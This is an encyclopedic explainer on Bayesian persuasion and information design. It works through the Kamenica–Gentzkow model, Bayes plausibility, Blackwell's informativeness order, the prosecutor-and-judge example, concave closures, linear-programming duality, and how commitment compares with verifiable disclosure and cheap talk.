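# Bayesian persuasion and information design

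## The elements of a persuasion problem

Bayesian persuasion is the part of game theory that studies how one party can influence what another does by choosing what information the other receives. The second party reasons correctly and knows what the first one wants. Information design is the wider subject, in which several people receive information and their choices affect one another. A drug company planning a clinical trial faces this kind of problem, as does a search engine deciding how prominently to show each advertisement. Neither pays its audience, and in the standard model neither can falsify a result. The drug company can still choose which trial to run, and it can benefit considerably from that choice.

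*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the model that most later work starts from. A sender chooses what information a receiver will get, and the receiver sees it and then acts. The receiver's best action depends on the state, an unknown fact such as whether a drug works. The sender and receiver start with the same probabilities for the possible states, called the prior. The receiver's payoff, u(a, ω), and the sender's, v(a, ω), both depend on the receiver's action a and the state ω, but the sender and receiver may want different things. For example, a company may want its drug approved whether or not it works, while the regulator wants to approve only drugs that do.

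The sender's one instrument is the information structure, a rule π that fixes, for each state, the probability of each message the receiver might see. For a medical test, the error rates make up the information structure, and the message is the word "positive" or "negative" on the report. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the structure a "signal", which is a nuisance, because other economists use that word for the message.) Play then runs as follows:

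1. The sender chooses an information structure, and the receiver sees which one.
2. Chance settles the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
3. The receiver sees a message, which the structure generates from the state.
4. The receiver revises her probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If two actions tie, the usual convention is that she takes the one the sender prefers.
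5. Both parties collect their payoffs.

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) stresses that the sender commits to the information structure before the state is realized and never needs to learn the state. Its example is a doctor who doesn't know what a patient has but can choose how accurate a test to order.

It matters just as much that the receiver sees the structure. A patient who doesn't know a test's error rates can't conclude anything from a positive result. Once she knows them, the sender's motive no longer affects how she interprets the result. A regulator may suspect, perhaps rightly, that a company chose its trial to make its drug look good, but she needs only the trial's error rates to interpret the result.

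### Bayes' rule and Bayes plausibility

The receiver turns a message into new probabilities, her posterior, by Bayes' rule. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a certain condition. The test comes back positive for 95 percent of the people who have it and for 5 percent of the people who don't. Among 10,000 people, the expected results are:

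| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 people with a positive result, 95 have the condition, so the posterior after a positive is 95/590, or about 16 percent. After a negative it is 5/9,410, or about 0.05 percent. A positive result is 19 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but healthy people outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so the odds that a person who tests positive is sick are only 19 to 99. People who overlook how rare the condition is may guess much higher than 16 percent, a mistake economists and psychologists call base-rate neglect.

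In general, a receiver who sees message s gives state ω the posterior probability

μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / P(s),

where μ₀(ω) is the prior, π(s | ω) is the probability of the message in that state, and P(s) is the overall probability of the message, which is the sum of π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′) over all the states ω′.

The average of the two posteriors from the test, weighted by how often each comes up, is 0.059 × (95/590) + 0.941 × (5/9,410) = 0.0095 + 0.0005 = 0.01. This must equal the prior because the test sorts the 100 sick people into two groups without changing their total number. The general proof multiplies the formula through by P(s) and adds up over all messages. Since the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to one in each state, only μ₀(ω) remains. Liang's intuition is that anyone who expects new evidence to change her mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

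A set of possible posteriors, each with its probability, is Bayes plausible if the probability-weighted average equals the prior μ₀. Every information structure produces such a set. Less obviously, for any Bayes plausible set there is an information structure that produces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow construct one by sending message s in state ω with probability μₛ(ω) τₛ / μ₀(ω), which produces the posterior μₛ with probability τₛ.

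Suppose 1 percent of a clinic's patients are sick, and the clinic wants a test that leaves each patient either certain of being healthy or with a 10 percent chance of being sick. These probabilities must average 1 percent, so a tenth of the patients must have a 10 percent chance and the rest zero. By Bayes' rule, the test must come back positive for every sick patient (0.10 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 1) and for one healthy patient in eleven (0.90 × 0.10 / 0.99 = 1/11). Among 10,000 patients, 100 sick and 900 healthy people test positive, so 10 percent of those who test positive are sick.

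The receiver's correct reasoning limits the sender only through the averaging condition. No test can make patients more worried on average. But actions often switch at a threshold (a patient either takes a treatment or doesn't), and a sender who chooses the posteriors also chooses how often they cross it. Kamenica and Gentzkow read the sender's best result off the concave closure, the lowest concave curve on or above the sender's payoff curve.

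### Comparing information structures

The statistician David Blackwell worked out what it should mean for one test to be better than another when nobody has specified what the test is for. One information structure is a garbling of another if someone who has only the second structure's message could reproduce the first structure's message by adding noise, without looking at the state. Liang's example is a test that gives the right answer three times in four. Running it once and running it twice independently are two different information structures. The single run is a garbling of the double run because anyone with two results can throw the second away.

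Under Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), Q is a garbling of P exactly when every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with P as with Q in every decision problem about the same states. P is then more informative than Q in Blackwell's order. Others had already proved one such equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof and removed the restriction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ranking in terms of posteriors, which the more informative structure spreads further around the same average. For example, with a prior of one half, one run of Liang's test leaves the receiver with a posterior of 75 or 25 percent, while two runs leave her with 90, 50 or 10 percent.

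Blackwell's order ranks only some pairs of tests. For example, one test might catch every sick person but also come back positive for half the healthy ones, while another never comes back positive for a healthy person but misses half the sick. Someone deciding whether to risk dangerous surgery may want the second test, while someone deciding whether to skip a minor precaution may want the first, and Blackwell's order leaves the pair unranked. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the order "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one that ranks more pairs.

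Every information structure is at least as informative as no information, so a lone decision maker never loses by looking at free information. A simpler argument is that she can ignore the message and do what she would have done without it, so she changes her action only when she expects to do better.

Suppose a treatment gives a person with the condition 19 units of benefit and does a healthy person 1 unit of harm. With no test, treating all 10,000 people would produce 1,900 units of benefit and 9,900 of harm, so nobody takes the treatment. With Liang's medical test, the 590 people who test positive take it, which produces 1,805 units of benefit and 495 of harm. If the treatment gave a sick person only 4 units of benefit, treating everyone who tests positive would produce 380 units of benefit and 495 of harm, so they would not take it. The test would then change nobody's decision, so it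 would neither help nor harm anyone.

Unlike a lone decision maker, a player in a game can end up worse off by becoming better informed, because opponents who know this may change their own behavior.

A receiver choosing for herself wants the most informative structure available, but the sender often doesn't want to provide it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest treating the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run, so that choosing an information structure means choosing how much to garble that result.

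The internet advertising model in a 2009 draft of Rayo and Segal's *Optimal Information Disclosure* shows the conflict clearly. A platform shows a user an ad, which has some value to her and earns the platform some profit if she clicks. She clicks when the value she expects exceeds the value of her time, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her probability of clicking therefore equals the value she expects, and her expected gain is half the square of that value.

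Suppose a platform shows two equally common ads, one worth 0.8 to the user and 0.2 to the platform, and the other worth 0.2 to the user and 0.8 to the platform. If labels let the user tell the ads apart, her average gain is 0.17 and the platform's average profit is 0.16. If the platform makes the ads look alike, she expects 0.5 from either, her average gain falls to 0.125, and the platform's average profit rises to 0.25. Rayo and Segal call the useful ads "baits" and the profitable ones "switches". The user knows that half of the ads she sees are switches, and clicking half the time is still the best she can do.

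### Commitment, verifiable disclosure and cheap talk

The model assumes commitment, meaning that the sender fixes the information structure in advance, in the receiver's sight, and cannot depart from it afterward. Under verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Under cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and is not bound by earlier promises. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as under either alternative, so their solution gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff even where commitment is unrealistic.

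### Origins of the theory

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the mathematics more than forty years before the 2011 paper, in reports they wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were hard to find. Sorin recalls in *Reviews and Comments* that in 1978 he could not get three of them until a colleague gave him copies. MIT Press did not publish the reports as a book until 1995.

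Aumann and Maschler studied repeated games in which one player knows which game they are playing and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. The informed player can't use her knowledge without giving some of it away. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a case with two equally likely games, a and b, where she earns nothing in the long run if she either reveals everything or plays as if she knew nothing. Her best plan is to choose one of two moves at random at the start and repeat it forever, picking the first move with probability 3/4 in game a and 1/4 in game b. Her opponent's probability for game a then goes from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there, and she secures an average payoff of 1 per round.

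In a repeated game, the informed player's opening move works as a message and her plan works as an information structure. Using the move this way does not lower her long-run average payoff, because a single round has no effect on it. Aumann and Maschler's "splitting lemma" is the converse half of Bayes plausibility, and shows how to produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. A recent survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), credits Aumann and Maschler with the technique and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the theorem about a committed sender.

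Economists approached the question from another direction in the 2000s. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), published in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo asked how much power a person has if she holds no secrets and controls only when the search for evidence stops. For example, the chair of a hiring committee might hear all news at the same time as everyone else, but be able to call a vote while opinion leans her way or ask for one more reference letter while it doesn't. The other members understand this and still can't undo its effect. They could draw conclusions from her silence if she were withholding a letter, but they learn nothing about the candidate from her decision not to request one that hasn't been written.

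In Rayo and Segal's (2010) advertising model, the sender commits in advance to a disclosure rule of its choosing, and the most profitable rule typically reveals only part of what the sender knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow then dropped most of the special assumptions. Their sender may choose any information structure, and their results hold for any prior and for payoffs of almost any form.

Bergemann and Morris extended the question from one receiver to many in work from 2013 onward, which they surveyed in 2019. They took the name "information design" from a 2015 paper by Ina Taneva. With several receivers, each has to consider what the others have learned and how they will act. The outcomes a designer can bring about are the Bayes correlated equilibria, joint distributions of states and actions in which every player finds it best to follow the recommended action. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model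 is the special case with a single player. If there are many players but the designer has no information that they lack, the problem reduces to communication in games, which Roger Myerson analyzed in the 1980s.

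## A prosecutor and a judge, and the general solution

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce their theory with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

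The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, which provides the commitment assumed in the model.

Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can double that number with a cruder investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge puts each one's probability of guilt at exactly one half and convicts. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

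The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule. If the investigation incriminates an innocent person with probability x, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x), which is at least one half only when x is at most 3/7. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, only 30 of 61 would be guilty and the judge would acquit all 61. Clearing some guilty defendants wouldn't help the prosecutor either, since the incriminated group can include at most one innocent person for each guilty one.

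| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she still convicts 60. She gains nothing from it. Without an investigation she wrongly acquits 30 guilty people, and with the prosecutor's she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones instead. Her payoff is the same either way, so the prosecutor takes the whole gain. (The defendants' payoffs do not enter the model.)

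### The concave closure

A sender could in principle choose among information structures with any number of messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 1 makes the search manageable by showing that he can restrict himself to recommending actions and can treat the problem as choosing a set of posteriors.

Suppose an investigation can produce many different reports, and several of them lead the judge to convict. The prosecutor can replace all of those with a single report, "convict". Convicting was the judge's best action after each of the original reports, so it is still her best action when she knows only that one of them occurred. She convicts in the same cases as before, so the prosecutor's payoff doesn't change. A sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions.

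The move from messages to posteriors relies on the fact that an information structure exists for every Bayes plausible set of posteriors. The receiver's action depends only on her posterior μ, so each posterior has a definite value to the sender,

v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(â(μ), ω), summed over the states ω,

where â(μ) is the action she takes at μ. The sender's problem is then to choose posteriors that average to the prior and make the average of v̂ as large as possible.

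With two states, the problem can be drawn as a graph, with the probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 below a probability of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. An investigation with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior of 0.3, and its expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining them. Full revelation joins the points at 0 and 1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.3. The points at 0 and 0.5 give 0.6, and no other pair gives more.

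Repeating this for every prior traces out the concave closure V. For the prosecutor, V rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. In general, every weighted average of points on the graph of v̂ corresponds to a Bayes plausible set of posteriors, and vice versa. These averages fill the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex region that contains it, and V is the hull's upper edge. The sender's best payoff is therefore V(μ₀), and he gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) exceeds v̂(μ₀), his payoff from providing no information.

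The graph also shows which posteriors to aim for, here 0 and 0.5. Putting these into the formula for building an information structure from its posteriors gives the same fraction, 3/7.

If v̂ is concave, no line between two of its points rises above it, so providing no information is optimal for the sender. If v̂ is convex, the highest lines join the points where the receiver is certain of the state, so full disclosure is optimal.

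### When persuasion helps, and what the best messages look like

Proposition 2 applies to problems too large to graph. The sender can benefit from persuasion only if there is information he would share. This means there is some belief μ such that, if he privately held it, he would prefer the receiver to act on μ rather than on the prior. If no such belief exists, every message leads her to an action he likes no better than the one she would have taken anyway.

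If there is such a belief, persuasion helps the sender whenever the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior. She then still takes that action at beliefs close to the prior, so the sender can use two messages. One moves her to the belief he would like to share, and the other moves her slightly the opposite way, to a belief at which she still takes the default action. He gains from the first message and loses nothing from the second. The argument also works when his payoff depends on the state, because his expected payoff from any fixed action is linear in beliefs, so its average across the two messages equals its value at the prior.

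When the receiver has finitely many actions, she strictly prefers one of them at almost every prior. But Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender's gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows. When the receiver's action varies continuously with her belief, the argument fails, and whether the sender gains depends on the curvature of v̂.

Propositions 4 and 5 describe the best messages, and each generalizes a feature of the prosecutor's investigation. The judge acquits only people she knows to be innocent. More generally, if the sender has a worst action, one he likes least in every state, then a receiver who takes it is certain that it's right for her. If she still thought another action might be better, the sender could send a separate message in the states where it is, and she would switch to something he prefers.

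When the judge convicts, she is also exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. By Proposition 5, a receiver whom the sender's best structure leaves uncertain about every state is indifferent between two actions (apart from some knife-edge payoffs). If she strictly preferred the action she took, the sender could send the message that led to it slightly more often, in states where she would otherwise take an action he likes less, and she would still respond the same way.

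A prosecutor who has followed the optimal plan never wants to order another test, whatever the result. If another test could raise his expected payoff at one of the posteriors, he could have included it in the original investigation, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

The judge gains nothing in this example because she has no other source of information. In *Constrained Information Design*, Doval and Skreta (2021) consider a judge who has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult a source of her own. She will hear him only if his investigation is at least as useful to her as that source. Suppose she would reach 80 correct verdicts out of 100 using her own source. The best investigation for the prosecutor then incriminates all 30 guilty defendants but only 20 innocent ones, so she convicts 50. He loses one conviction for each extra correct verdict she could reach with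 her own source.

Doval and Skreta show that two posteriors are still enough in this example. With N states and K additional constraints, the sender may need up to N + K posteriors.

### A lobbyist and a product trial

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician who wants the best policy for society, which is the state ω, a number between 0 and 1. The politician's loss is the squared distance between the policy she picks and ω, so she picks the expected value of ω. The lobbyist's loss is the squared distance between her policy and his ideal, αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much his ideal changes with ω.

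Expanding the square gives v̂(μ) as (2α − 1)(E[ω])² plus terms whose average does not depend on the study. When α is above 1/2, v̂ is convex and the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study. When α is below 1/2, v̂ is concave and he commissions nothing. When α equals 1/2, every study is equally good for him.

The lobbyist's choice switches at α = 1/2 because he wants policy to move by α for each unit change in the state. Policy moves by one unit if the study is fully revealing and doesn't move at all without a study. When α is above 1/2, it is closer to one than to zero, so he prefers the fully revealing study.

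Suppose the best policy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the lobbyist's target ω\* is 2. With α = 0.8, his ideal policies are 0.4 and 1.2 respectively, and his average loss is 0.10 with a study that reveals the best policy and 0.25 without one. With α = 0.2, his ideal policies are 1.6 and 1.8, and his average loss is 1.60 with the study and 1.45 without it. Moving the target from 2 to 10 makes all these losses much larger, but the study still lowers his loss by 0.15 when α = 0.8 and raises it by 0.15 when α = 0.2. The lobbyist can therefore want a very different policy level from the politician and still pay for an honest study, provided that they agree enough on how policy should respond to the facts.

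Partially revealing studies have no advantage in this example, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer three possible explanations: the intended audience is not fully rational, the lobbyist can distort the results afterward, or the payoffs differ from those in the example. The third explanation needs no unusual assumptions. A regulator who must either approve or reject a product resembles the judge more than the politician, and a slanted investigation is the prosecutor's best way to persuade the judge.

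Their other example is a firm deciding what kind of trial to offer a consumer, such as a test drive or a limited version of some software. The state is how well the product suits her, a value between 0 and 1. She buys if the expected value is at least the value of her outside option, and without a trial she would not buy. Her decision depends only on the expected state, so one can plot the firm's payoff against that single number, however many states there are. By Proposition 3, the firm gains from some trial exactly when the concave closure of this simpler graph lies above the graph at the prior mean. But the height of the closure is only an upper bound on what the firm can achieve.

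Suppose the match value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the outside option is worth 0.7. If the trial reveals the exact value, 30 percent of consumers buy. The firm does better with a trial that reveals only whether the value is above or below 0.4. Consumers above 0.4 then expect an average of 0.7, which is just enough for them to buy, so 60 percent do. The simpler graph gives an upper bound of 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. The trial can't reach that bound because everyone who doesn't buy would need an expected value of zero, and almost no consumers have a match value that low.

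The 60 percent who buy are indifferent between buying and not buying, as Proposition 5 requires, and the rest are sure the product isn't for them, as Proposition 4 requires. Consumers as a group gain nothing from the trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the firm to a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy a certain car, which makes the others more willing to pay for it.

### Why closer preferences can reduce the information sent

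Closer preferences, as measured by α, lead the lobbyist to reveal more, but they lead the prosecutor to reveal less. Suppose a second judge worries less about wrongful convictions, which brings her preferences closer to the prosecutor's, and convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.4. He can now incriminate 45 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, for 75 convictions, and his investigation is a garbling of the one he would have used on the first judge. A third judge, who convicts at 0.3, would convict all 100 defendants without an investigation, so he provides none.

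Kamenica and Gentzkow's general explanation involves two opposing effects. The sender gains more from informing a receiver who responds to information as he would like, but he also needs less information to sway her. He is never worse off when her preferences move closer to his.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, work out when a change in the sender's payoff curve has a predictable effect on how much he reveals. They study problems where only the mean of the receiver's posterior matters. If the curve becomes more convex, in a coarse sense they define, the sender never switches to a strictly less informative structure, whatever the prior. He need not switch to a more informative one, because many pairs of structures can't be ranked by informativeness.

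To guarantee more information, the curve must also satisfy a condition they call the crater property, which they describe as demanding. Curves that are first convex and then concave satisfy it. If more than the mean matters, or if the prior changes instead of the curve, they prove that no general conclusion holds except in trivial cases.

### Many states, linear programs and prices

The graphical method works for two or three states. With more states a belief has too many dimensions to draw, and with an interval of states it has infinitely many. If only the mean matters, the simpler graph helps, but it may give only a bound, as the product trial shows.

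An alternative is to write the problem as a linear program, meaning the maximization of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist. Since the sender needs only to recommend actions, his choice consists of the probabilities π(a | ω) of recommending action a in state ω. He maximizes

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω), summed over states and actions,

subject to a condition for each recommended action a and each alternative b:

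Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, summed over states.

Under this condition, called obedience, a receiver told to take action a does at least as well by taking it as by taking b. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to one in each state.

Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example in which a financial adviser informs an investor who is choosing between two stocks. Each stock is independently of type L, M or H with equal probability. In the short run, the types return 0, slightly more than 1, and 2, respectively. In the long run, type M returns 1 and the others return 0. The investor cares about short-run returns and the adviser about long-run ones. If the adviser tells her everything, she buys a type H stock whenever there is one, and the expected long-run return is 1/3, the same as if she had no information.

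The adviser does better by recommending the type M stock when there is exactly one and otherwise recommending a stock at random. When there is exactly one, the recommended stock earns slightly more than 1 in the short run, while the other is equally likely to be L or H and so earns 1 on average. Otherwise the two stocks have the same expected return. The investor therefore follows the recommendation, and the expected long-run return rises to 5/9.

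Each additional stock triples the number of states, from nine with two stocks to 59,049 with ten. Whether the problem remains manageable depends on its structure. Dughmi and Xu found an efficient algorithm for when the payoffs of the different actions are independent draws from the same distribution. If the payoffs are independent but have different distributions, computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of very difficult counting problems. For general distributions, the sender can solve the linear program on a random sample of states if he accepts a small loss in payoff and recommendations that are only approximately obedient.

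Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose variables work like prices. In *The persuasion duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024) explain the dual of the persuasion problem with a producer and a wholesaler. The producer owns resources, which represent the states, in the quantities given by the prior. Each posterior μ is a production process that uses resources in fixed proportions and earns v̂(μ). The wholesaler wants to buy all the resources at the lowest total cost, but the prices p(ω) must be high enough that no process earns more than the resources it uses would sell for. At any such prices, the total cost of the resources is at least as high as the producer's income from any plan, so a plan that earns exactly that cost is optimal.

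In the prosecutor's problem, the right prices are 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. A posterior μ then costs 2μ, which is never less than the prosecutor's payoff of 0 below one half and 1 at or above it. The whole stock of defendants costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so no investigation can produce convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. The price is 2 because each guilty defendant lets the prosecutor convict two people, one of them innocent. The cost equals the payoff only at posteriors of 0 and 0.5, so an optimal investigation can produce only those two.

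Prices also confirm the solution to the product-trial problem, which has infinitely many states. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that when only the mean matters, a trial is optimal if some convex price curve lies on or above the firm's payoff and has an average equal to the firm's sales. One such curve is 0 for match values up to 0.4 and then rises in a straight line to 2 at a value of 1. It equals 1 at 0.7, where consumers start to buy. Its average over all match values is 0.6, so no trial can sell to more than 60 percent of consumers.

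Dworczak and Martini (2019) had earlier used a similar analogy in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, where the sender is a consumer who has the prior as her endowment and buys posteriors at market prices.

*Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach* (Kolotilin, 2018) uses prices to study a receiver with her own information. Suppose one student in five is good, and an employer hires a student when the probability that the student is good is at least one half. The school chooses how to grade, and the employer holds an interview that judges the student correctly with probability p. For a top grade to persuade the employer even after a bad interview, a fraction p of the students who receive it must be good. A middling grade persuades her only after a good interview, so only a fraction 1 − p must be good. Because the school has a limited supply of good students,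 these fractions act as the prices of the two grades. Per good student used, the top grade yields 1/p hires and the middling grade 2p.

The school therefore switches from top grades to middling ones when p passes 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the interview is right 70 percent of the time, the school gives top grades to 29 percent of its students, and the employer hires all of them, 70 percent of whom are good. If the interview is right 75 percent of the time, the school gives middling grades to 80 percent of its students, and the employer hires 30 percent of all students, half of whom are good. Her gain then falls to zero if a bad hire costs her as much as a good one earns her. The better interview makes her worse off because the school responds by revealing less.

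With infinitely many states, the best prices may not exist, although Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that they do whenever there is a limit on how fast v̂ can change with beliefs. Finding them can also be hard. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, note that most progress has come in the special case where both parties' payoffs are linear in the state.

### What if the judge breaks ties the other way?

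At the prosecutor's optimum, the judge is exactly indifferent after an incriminating result, and the solution assumes that she convicts. In the original example, little depends on this. If the investigation incriminates slightly fewer than three in seven of the innocent, she strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate is just below 60 percent. (How people actually behave near indifference is a question for experiments.)

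Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, change the example so that the assumption matters. The prior probability of guilt is now 0.25, and the judge can sentence a convicted defendant to life in prison or to death. She is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. The usual solution clears half of the defendants and leaves the other half with a 50 percent probability of guilt. If the judge then chooses life sentences, the prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.5. If she chooses death sentences, it is −0.5, and he would have done better with no investigation. Stronger evidence can't make her prefer a life sentence to a death sentence. Any payoff from 0 to 0.5 is possible in equilibrium, depending on how she breaks ties.

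Lipnowski and colleagues reply that such cases are exceptional. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and every state has positive prior probability. If each action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief, the sender gets Kamenica and Gentzkow's payoff in every equilibrium. The proof moves each posterior slightly toward a belief at which the action the sender wants is the only best one. This breaks the tie in his favor and barely lowers his payoff. The condition fails in the sentencing example because neither sentence is ever the judge's only best choice.

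The condition holds for almost all receiver payoffs. When it holds and the sender cares only about the receiver's action, a small chance that the sender can secretly alter the message also barely changes the sender's payoff.

This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't always make the prediction reliable. The prosecutor's payoff is about 0.5 if the judge slightly prefers life sentences and 0 if she slightly prefers death sentences. Each case has a unique answer, but an economist who can't measure such a small preference won't know which one applies.

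A receiver might also settle for an action that is only nearly the best. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) shows that when the sender has to allow for this, recommending actions may no longer be optimal, so the first step of the general solution fails. The paper gives efficient algorithms for problems with few states or few actions. In the original example, if the judge might acquit whenever convicting would raise her expected payoff by less than 0.1, the prosecutor would have to raise the probability of guilt to 0.55, and the conviction rate would fall only from 60 percent to about 55 percent.

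## A school's grades and the value of being able to commit

The prosecutor can persuade the judge because the law makes him report whatever his investigation finds. Most people who supply information have more freedom. A school can announce a strict grading policy and then ignore it, and an employer who sees one applicant's transcript can't tell.

Suppose 30 percent of a school's students are strong and the rest are weak. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, so she is willing to hire any student who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. The school knows which students are strong and wants her to hire as many as possible. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu 2022) uses almost the same example.

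If the school can commit to a grading policy, its problem is the same as the prosecutor's. Its best policy gives a top grade to every strong student and three in seven weak ones, and the employer hires 60 of the 100 students. Without commitment, the result depends on whether the school can prove what it claims.

| Rule | Strong students hired per 100 | Weak students hired per 100 | Employer's gain |
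|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a grading policy | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Verifiable transcripts | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) treat all three rules as cases of one model. In this model, the ability to commit leads the school to reveal more if it can't prove anything and less if it can prove everything.

### Transcripts that the school can withhold but not fake

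Suppose a transcript proves whether a student is strong, and the school can hide it but not forge it. The school shows its strong students' transcripts so that the employer will hire them. When the employer sees no transcript, she concludes that the student is weak. She therefore hires 30 students out of 100, the same number as if the school had shown every transcript.

With more than two levels of ability, the same reasoning works in steps, a process economists call unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose four students have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the employer pays each one the ability she expects. If the school proves nothing, each student earns 2.5, so the school does better to prove the abilities of the students at 3 and 4. The employer now expects only 1.5 from the other two, so the school proves the ability of the student at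 2 as well. The employer can then work out the ability of the last student.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) points out that unravelling requires a receiver who responds to every small improvement in her beliefs. An employer who only decides whether to hire doesn't do that. In one of the paper's examples, restated for a school, students' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer hires a student whose expected ability is at least 0.75. If the school proves every student's exact ability, she hires a quarter of them.

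In another equilibrium, the school proves only that each student in the top half has an ability of at least 0.5. Their average ability is 0.75, so the employer hires all of them, which is as many as she would hire if the school could commit. The school gains nothing by proving more about its best students, and it can't make the same claim about anyone below 0.5 because it would be false. The employer therefore may not learn everything, even though the school can prove everything.

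The original school can't use this method to place 60 students. Its 70 weak students are all alike, so anything it can truthfully say about 30 of them is also true of the other 40. If a vague statement got some weak students hired, the school would make it about all 70.

Adding a second kind of job can also prevent a school that can't commit from getting the payoff it would get with commitment. Suppose the employer offers a junior job at an expected ability of 0.5 and a senior job at 0.75, and the school values a senior placement at 1. If the school values a junior placement at 0.5, it can still do as well without commitment as with it. If it values a junior placement at 0.6, the best policy with commitment would put some students with abilities above 0.75 in the junior group to raise that group's average. Without commitment, the school would rather prove those students' ability and get them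 senior jobs.

### Choosing what to learn

So far the school has known who is strong. Suppose instead that it has to test its students to find out, and the employer can see which test it uses. The school picks a test that every strong student and three in seven weak students pass. It then sees the results in private and can hide them but can't fake them.

The school shows every pass, and the employer concludes that a student without a result failed. This unravelling reveals everything the school knows, which is only the test results. The employer therefore hires 60 students, the same number as if the school had committed to a grading policy.

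Gentzkow and Kamenica proved in a separate paper that this holds for any preferences. If a sender publicly chooses what to learn and can then report only verifiable results, forcing him to disclose everything would not change the possible outcomes. In this setting, he can commit without having to keep a promise about how he will report, as long as he cannot learn more in secret or fake what he has learned.

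If the school could fake the results, it would report a pass for every student and the employer would hire nobody. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study this combination of public learning and unverifiable reports. They find that communication depends mainly on how each party's payoff from an action changes with the state. If the actions that become more attractive to the receiver when the state changes become less attractive to the sender, the sender can't tell the receiver anything useful, even if they rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

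The employer also has to see which test the school used. If she saw only a certificate marked "pass", the school would choose a test that everyone passes. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies disclosure when the learning is hidden.

### Cheap talk

Now suppose the school knows its students' abilities but cannot prove them, so a grade is only a claim. If some grade persuaded the employer to hire, the school would give it to every student. Only 30 percent of the students with that grade would be strong, so she would not hire them. In equilibrium she ignores grades and hires nobody.

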